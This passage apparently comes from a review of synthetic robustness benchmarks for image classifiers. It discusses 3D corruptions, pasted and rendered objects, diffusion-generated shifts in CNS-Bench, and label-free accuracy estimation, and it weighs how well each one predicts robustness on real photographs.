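Kar and colleagues' 20 corruptions include blur that depends on distance, camera shake that moves near objects more than far ones, and several changes of light and viewpoint. For the lighting changes, a graphics program adds lamps to a three-dimensional model of the scene and computes how their light falls on its surfaces. One version puts a flash at the camera, and another puts a lamp out of view so that objects cast shadows. These effects require a surface model of the scene, which ordinary photographs lack, so for ImageNet they estimated distances with a separate network and applied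 the corruptions to the validation photographs.

Trends on this version of ImageNet were similar to those on ImageNet-C, with some differences. For example, adding AugMix to DeepAugment improved scores much more on ImageNet-C than on the new corruptions, as one would expect if part of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from the training augmentations resembling its corruptions.

Labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce and expensive, so Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their edits against Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for producing realistic effects. They refocused 200 images with both methods and measured the errors of one network, which estimates the direction each surface faces. The errors had a correlation of 0.80, higher than with ordinary defocus blur. This supports the refocusing edit, but only by comparing it with another kind of edit rather than with real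 photographs. Because the correlation is across images for a single network, it shows that the same images are hard under both methods, but not whether the same networks would be robust under both. The comparison also did not test changes in lighting.

Training on the new edits helped in some of these tests. A network already trained on standard corruptions had an error of 6.50 on the After Effects images, and further training with the three-dimensional edits reduced it to 4.94. On OASIS, a collection of ordinary photographs, the average angular error rose slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65. For real blurred photographs and online video, Kar and colleagues show improved predictions but mostly have no correct answers to score them against.

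### Pasted and rendered objects

Djolonga and colleagues built a test for object size, position and rotation by pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds. *SI-Score* (2021), a later paper about the same dataset, reports 611,608 images made from 614 objects in 62 classes and 867 backgrounds. Because the object and background are known, a researcher can shrink a toucan or move it into a corner without changing anything else. But a flat cut-out can only rotate within the image plane and keeps the shading of its original photograph, so a researcher can't turn a chair to show its back or relight it from the left.

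Djolonga and colleagues found that larger models and more training data made networks less sensitive to all three factors and more accurate on the natural test sets. This is consistent with the pasted-object test measuring something real, but larger models and more data help with nearly everything, so it is a weak test of whether pasted objects can show which of two equally accurate models is more robust. They also found that many models were more accurate on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet when tested at a better-chosen image resolution. Resolution changes how large an object appears to the network, so apparent size probably matters in real photographs too. That supports including size as a factor in the synthetic test, but not using the test's scores as a proxy for real-world robustness.

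PUG, by Bordes and colleagues (2023), renders whole objects and treats pose and lighting as separate settings. A tester can change the lighting while keeping the pose fixed, which would separate two causes of failure that are mixed in ObjectNet. Testers can use these settings to find out what made a network fail on a rendering, but not whether, or how often, it would fail on a photograph. For instance, the networks that Abbas and Deny tested lost far less accuracy on real video than on rendered objects.

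Renderings also need a three-dimensional model for every class, as *CNS-Bench* notes, and some conditions, such as snow, are hard to render at all.

### Generated images and gradual shifts

*CNS-Bench* gets around the need for three-dimensional models by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The researchers first adjusted the generator so that its pictures looked more like ImageNet's. Then, for each of 100 classes and 14 changes of style or weather, they trained a small addition to the generator's weights:

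$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, and $s$ sets the strength of the change. With $s = 0$ the generator draws an ordinary toucan, and with $s = 2.5$ it might draw one covered in snow. The addition is off for the first quarter of the steps, which largely fix the layout, so the bird keeps roughly the same shape and position as $s$ increases.

For some changes, the ranking of models depended on how strong the change was. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures when the painting style was weak, but more when it was strong. With the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. Averaging over strengths would hide these differences, and a test at one strength predicts a real condition only if the strength of that condition is known. Results at the lowest strengths need some caution, because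 people could clearly see the intended change in only 24% of pictures at $s = 1$, compared with 84% at $s = 2.5$.

Rankings also changed when the researchers removed the effect of standard accuracy. DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, looked more robust than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but ConvNeXt ranked higher after the correction.

A test can mistake a generator's errors for the classifier's. If the generator is given the prompt "a cartoon saxophone" and produces a shapeless piece of brass, the test counts any answer other than "saxophone" as wrong, even though the classifier made no mistake. The problem gets worse as the change gets stronger. In a sample of snow and cartoon pictures, checks by software and people accepted 2,110 of 2,966 (71%) at the highest strength. If a classifier recognised 90% of the valid pictures and none of the others, it would score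 64% without filtering, and 26 of the missing 36 points would be due to the generator.

Filtering creates the opposite risk. The researchers first tried a common method, which discards pictures that CLIP doesn't match to the class name. This caught 90% of the bad pictures but also threw out 36% of the good ones, including many hard ones, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. Their own filter combines four checks and throws out only 12% of the good pictures. People checked a final sample of 300 pictures and found three that did not show the right class.

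The filter still relies on CLIP and DINOv2, and *CNS-Bench* also tests models from both families. The filter is more likely to remove pictures that confuse these models, which could inflate their scores. Any filter can also let wrong labels through. Many classifiers fail suddenly on cartoon pictures at around $s = 1.5$, possibly because they answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and a defensible answer.

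*CNS-Bench* compares its generated images with real photographs from OOD-CV, which shows ten kinds of object under separately labelled changes, including weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training photographs was about 95% accurate on generated weather up to $s = 1.5$, after which its accuracy declined, most steeply in fog. On the real photographs it scored 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, below its accuracy on the generated ones. The researchers attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor image quality. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but there were only 24 real fog photographs, so the accuracy measured on them has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The comparison also used only one network, so it can't show whether a model that beats another in generated fog would beat it in real fog.

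Training on the generated images provides some further evidence that they are realistic. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of these images and ImageNet's raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6% and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by two points. However, the generator had learned from web images, which include paintings and toys, so the classifier may have indirectly received extra training data.

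Web data causes another problem for the older corruption tests. Photographs on the web are often blurred, grainy or heavily compressed, so the collections used to train models such as CLIP may already contain the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C for that reason, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images. LAION-C (2025) therefore offers new distortions, which can test models on images unlike their training data. But a distortion that is rare on the web may also be rare in the real world, in which case it would be a poor guide to how models handle dim rooms or overturned chairs.

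### How close the existing tests come

None of the comparisons by Laugros and colleagues, Kar and colleagues or *CNS-Bench* meets all three conditions for a proxy. Laugros and colleagues used real test sets and a range of models, but mixed many factors and did not remove the effect of accuracy. Kar and colleagues checked one factor against other edited images. *CNS-Bench* compared the right factor with real photographs, but for only one network. Mintun and colleagues can explain which synthetic scores to distrust, and SI-Score, PUG and LAION-C improve control or novelty, but none of this is evidence that synthetic scores predict robustness on real photographs.

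The result that still comes closest to showing that it can is the strong agreement between simulated and real blur in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, though they measured it using raw error. Synthetic testing therefore doesn't seem to fail in principle, and a test that closely imitates one real change may well predict robustness to that change.

Some of the missing comparisons could use existing photographs. Researchers could use the re-photographed ImageNet pictures to test whether effective robustness to synthetic noise predicts effective robustness to real changes of exposure. OOD-CV labels changes of pose, so it could provide a first check on PUG and other rendered tests, although it covers only ten kinds of object and its photographs often differ in more than one way. Researchers would probably have to take new photographs to test the effect of moving a lamp around a real object.

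Someone who already has photographs from the place where a classifier will work can sometimes do without a proxy, even if nobody has labelled them. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, estimate accuracy from the classifier's answers alone. They put the class probabilities for $n$ images and $k$ classes into a table $P$ and compute

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_{*}}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

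where $\lVert P \rVert_{*}$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. With two images and two classes, the score is 1 if the classifier confidently gives each image a different label. It is 0.71 if the classifier confidently gives both the same label, and 0.5 if it is undecided about both. A classifier that calls everything in a dark room a "television" would thus score lower than its confidence alone would suggest. Deng and colleagues found this the most reliable of 12 such measures, both for estimating one model's accuracy on different test sets and for ranking several models on the same one. It can mislead when the real photographs are mostly of a few classes, since a correct classifier would then repeat the same labels too.
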